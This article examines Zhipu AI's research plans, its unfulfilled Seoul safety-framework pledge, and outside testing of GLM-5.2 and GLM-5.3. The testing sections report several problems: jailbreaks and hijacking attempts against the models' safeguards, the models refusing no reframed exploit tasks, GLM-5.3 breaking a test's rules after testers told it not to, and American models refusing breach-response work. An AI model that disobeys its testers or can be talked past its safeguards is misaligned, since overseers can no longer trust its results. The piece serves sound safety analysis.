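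The letter was probably meant partly for investors. As 字母榜 pointed out, it came two days after Zhipu's July share placement, and the company intended to spend the money raised by the end of 2027, about the period the plan covers, so the letter may have been a way to explain what the money was for.

Tang named four research aims. One was long-horizon tasks, which he had called the most likely breakthrough of the year in a post in May. He compared today's models to a knowledgeable consultant who answers one question at a time, and wanted them to work more like an employee who takes a goal and works on it for hours or weeks. His example was a hacker looking for a flaw in a program, who has to read the code, set up a test system, try several attacks and rule out false alarms. An AI might be no more talented than a top hacker, but thousands of copies of it can work around the clock.

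He also wanted autonomous agent systems, in which many AIs divide up a job. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* describes them as "digital employees" that debate, review each other's code and allocate resources. They are very close to OpenAI's organiser stage, which was missing from Zhang Fan's levels.

The aim of full self-training corresponds to his level 4, which The Standard describes as creating new knowledge through self-play between AIs. In self-play, copies of a model compete or set each other problems, and the results become training material. It worked for Go because the rules decide who has won. In programming, tests can show whether code works, which is one reason a company that specialises in code might expect to get further with self-play. Many other subjects have no comparable way to check results. Two models can converge on a bad theory of history,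 and training on that result would only reinforce it.

The last aim was safety governance, meaning constraints that grow stronger as the models become more capable. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reported that Tang singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behavior. The more Zhipu succeeds at self-training, the more it will need something like this. People who write or label training data have some idea of what they are teaching a model, but if models produce the data for each other, researchers will have to find out afterwards what the models have learned.

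## What did Zhipu promise on safety in Seoul, and what has it done since?

In May 2024 Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that would say which severe risks it would test for and what level of risk it would not accept. It has not published one. The company has since done some of what a framework would cover, most visibly in August 2026, when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to do safety work. Outside testers later found that the model's safeguards were easy to bypass.

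Liu has made no known public statement on AI safety or regulation. Zhang Peng spoke for the company in Seoul, and Tang Jie has since argued on its behalf that open models are safer.

### What the signatories undertook

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists eight numbered promises. Each company promises to assess the severe risks of its models, including before release. It also promises to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it chose them and how it will keep its models below them. If it can't keep a model below them, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". For example, a company might decide never to release a model that gives an amateur real help in making a biological weapon, and name the tests that would show whether a model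 does.

Each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government where appropriate. It may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, though it should still share more with governments. So Zhipu may have told Chinese officials things the public doesn't know. Telling them privately would not satisfy its promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025.

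Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In the same announcement, Zhang Peng said that work on AGI brought a responsibility to develop robust safety measures and align AI with human values. He mentioned no specific risk or threshold.

The commitments cover only "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. The deadline for a framework applied to every signatory, whatever models it had at the time, so it would be a weak excuse for Zhipu to argue that its models don't count because they have always been some months behind. By August 2026 Zhipu was also comparing its own model with one of Anthropic's strongest, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber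 Defence* (2026).

In December 2024 Zhipu also signed the safety commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, along with companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and do research on frontier safety. Much of this overlaps with the Seoul text, but the Chinese commitments include no thresholds of intolerable risk and no deadline for a published framework, so they do not replace the framework Zhipu had promised for the Paris summit.

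### The missing framework

Zhipu still had no published framework in summer 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), and it isn't known to have published one since. The index grades AI companies and is produced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. METR, a research organisation that tracks these frameworks, has listed twelve companies that have published one, and Zhipu isn't among them.

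Mistral, a French developer that also signed the commitments, has no framework either, and several signatories that published one have since loosened it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Outsiders could notice those changes only because the earlier pledges were in writing, and Zhipu has published nothing detailed enough for them to make the same comparison.

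The gap shows in what Zhipu releases alongside its models. The institute looked for tests of whether GLM-5 could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and found no details of any. Zhipu reported a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of finding vulnerabilities in real software, but presented it as a measure of ability, and the institute did not count it as risk assessment. A framework would specify what score calls for stronger precautions.

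### The AI Safety Index

The institute grades companies about twice a year. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then grade each company in the areas they know, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades. The experts include Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

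Zhipu received an F in summer 2025, a D (1.12 out of 4.3) in winter 2025 and a D- (0.88) in summer 2026. Some press reports wrongly gave the winter grade as F. The latest score put Zhipu fifth of nine companies, 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. The decline from winter is too small to mean much, because the institute added two indicators and a new panel member in between.

| Area, summer 2026 | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | Anthropic |
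| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | B+ |

Zhipu's best grade was for current harms, a category based mostly on standard safety tests, where it beat Meta and xAI. It has no safety framework, but it avoided an F in that category because the experts gave it some credit for signing commitments and having a dedicated safety team.

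It was also one of five companies to answer the survey, which asks about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety staff. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer. The experts thought Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some ability to respond to incidents and with measures against threats from models in internal use. They found no clear governance structure and no whistleblowing channel. They also criticised its "complete passivity" in leaving existential safety to government guidance. The institute used identical words about Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, so this criticism is probably more a judgement on Chinese companies in general than a finding about Zhipu.

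The index may favour Western habits of disclosure, because it depends heavily on public documents. The institute admits it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. American companies often publish voluntary policies, while Chinese companies answer mainly to regulators. Chinese rules require them to file their algorithms and carry out security assessments before deployment, with fines of up to RMB50 million or 5% of turnover. The institute accepts this may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary commitments, and it gave the panel a summary of the Chinese rules for each area.

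The objection has some force for ordinary harms such as illegal content or the misuse of personal data, but much less for the risks that the Seoul commitments address. The institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier risks. Shenzhen has a local regulation on high-risk applications, but it doesn't apply to a Beijing company. A Shanghai standard that lists malicious software, biological weapons, deception and self-replication is still a draft. Zhipu also chose to promise a framework, so asking for it hardly imposes a foreign custom.

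More seriously, the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grade does not cover the two more capable models that Zhipu released over the following three months.

### What testers found in GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because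 of its hacking ability.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. When CAISI made 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, the model refused most of them, even when the testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. But it never refused when given ten exploit-development tasks that weren't framed as openly malicious. Its refusals seem to depend more on the stated purpose of a request than on the work involved. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

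GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent work for them. None of the public attacks CAISI tried succeeded. Against attacks CAISI developed for each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, also placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI's result looks worse for GLM-5.2 than CAISI's, perhaps because SaferAI's tasks were closer to CAISI's exploit exercises than to its openly malicious questions.

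Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached an estimate similar to CAISI's. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The British estimate is a useful check because a reader might suspect CAISI of exaggerating the threat, since it is part of the Commerce Department, which put Zhipu on the Entity List.

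CAISI's comparison of safeguards favours the American models in one way, because CAISI tested them with the filters their makers use on the public service but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters Zhipu may use on its own API. The comparison is therefore an unfair test of how carefully the companies run their services, but a reasonable measure of what people can get from the model, since anyone with enough computing power can do what CAISI did. A determined person could also remove the model's built-in refusals, which CAISI left in place, and so could obtain at least as much as CAISI did.

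### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Zhipu handled its next model, GLM-5.3, more cautiously. On 14 August it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Only selected security partners had access in the meantime. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

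The risk came partly from Zhipu's deliberate choice to have the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, almost twice the score Zhipu had reported for GLM-5 six months earlier.

The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the model's weights. Screening and monitoring can protect Zhipu's own service, but people who download the model don't have to run them.

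CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, described it as the most capable open-weight model for hacking yet released and about four months behind the leading American systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude.

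Fasano and Fleischer work for Anthropic, which sells a closed competitor and benefits if people think open models are dangerous. But the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks, AsiaOne reported. The model completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar set. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

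Irregular also found that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to. This is a problem for any company that sets thresholds by test score, because a score that counts only successes doesn't show whether the model broke the test's rules to achieve them.

### Does openness make AI safer?

In an internal memo seen by Bloomberg, Tang Jie argued that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* connects this to the familiar argument for open-source software that many independent people will find flaws faster than a small team working in private.

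Some evidence supports him. Zhipu says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Refusals meant to stop attackers can also block people responding to an attack. Axios reported that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the leading American models refused to help.

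But the analogy with software fails when it comes to repairs. The maintainers of an open-source program can fix a security flaw, and users have every reason to install the fix. If somebody finds a way round the safeguards of GLM-5.3, Zhipu can improve the next model, but the old copies stay as they are, and a person who wants to misuse one has no reason to replace it. The Next Web notes that supporters of closed models make the same objection, and Zhipu acknowledged when it announced GLM-5.3 that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

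Tang could still be right overall if defenders gain more than attackers from the same abilities. Much then depends on how long defenders have those abilities before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. They had about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. Zhipu gave its own partners two weeks, which is not long to find serious flaws, write fixes and get them installed.

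The Chinese government may make the decision for Tang. Shortly before his memo, Reuters reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced open models.

### What can a promise not to deploy mean for an open model?

The Seoul commitments include protecting unreleased model weights but don't mention released ones, so they suit models that stay on their makers' computers. A company can't recall weights once it publishes them, so it must judge correctly beforehand whether to release them, allowing for what people may later do to the model with better tools.

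The promise can still mean something if Zhipu judges a model by how dangerous it would be without safeguards. Under the commitments, companies are supposed to consider foreseeable misuse and how well their precautions work, and people can be expected to remove the refusals from an open model. If a model would be intolerably dangerous without them, releasing its weights breaks the promise, even if the model reliably refuses in Zhipu's own tests. Zhipu already keeps some models private, and it could still sell access to such a model through its API, with screening and monitoring. It could also try to leave the most dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but this would be difficult for hacking, which requires the same skills as the programming its customers pay for.

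By this standard, the delay of GLM-5.3 was an improvement on Zhipu's earlier practice but did not fulfil the promise. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts Zhipu's temporary guardrails with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. Zhipu also announced how long the delay would last before it had finished testing. It may have been prepared to extend the delay, but it is not known to have said what result would have led it to keep the weights private. A safety framework would specify this, for example by ruling out publication of any model that, with its refusals removed, completes more than a certain share of simulated attacks. Without such a rule, outsiders can't tell whether GLM-5.3 passed a test or would have been released whatever the result.
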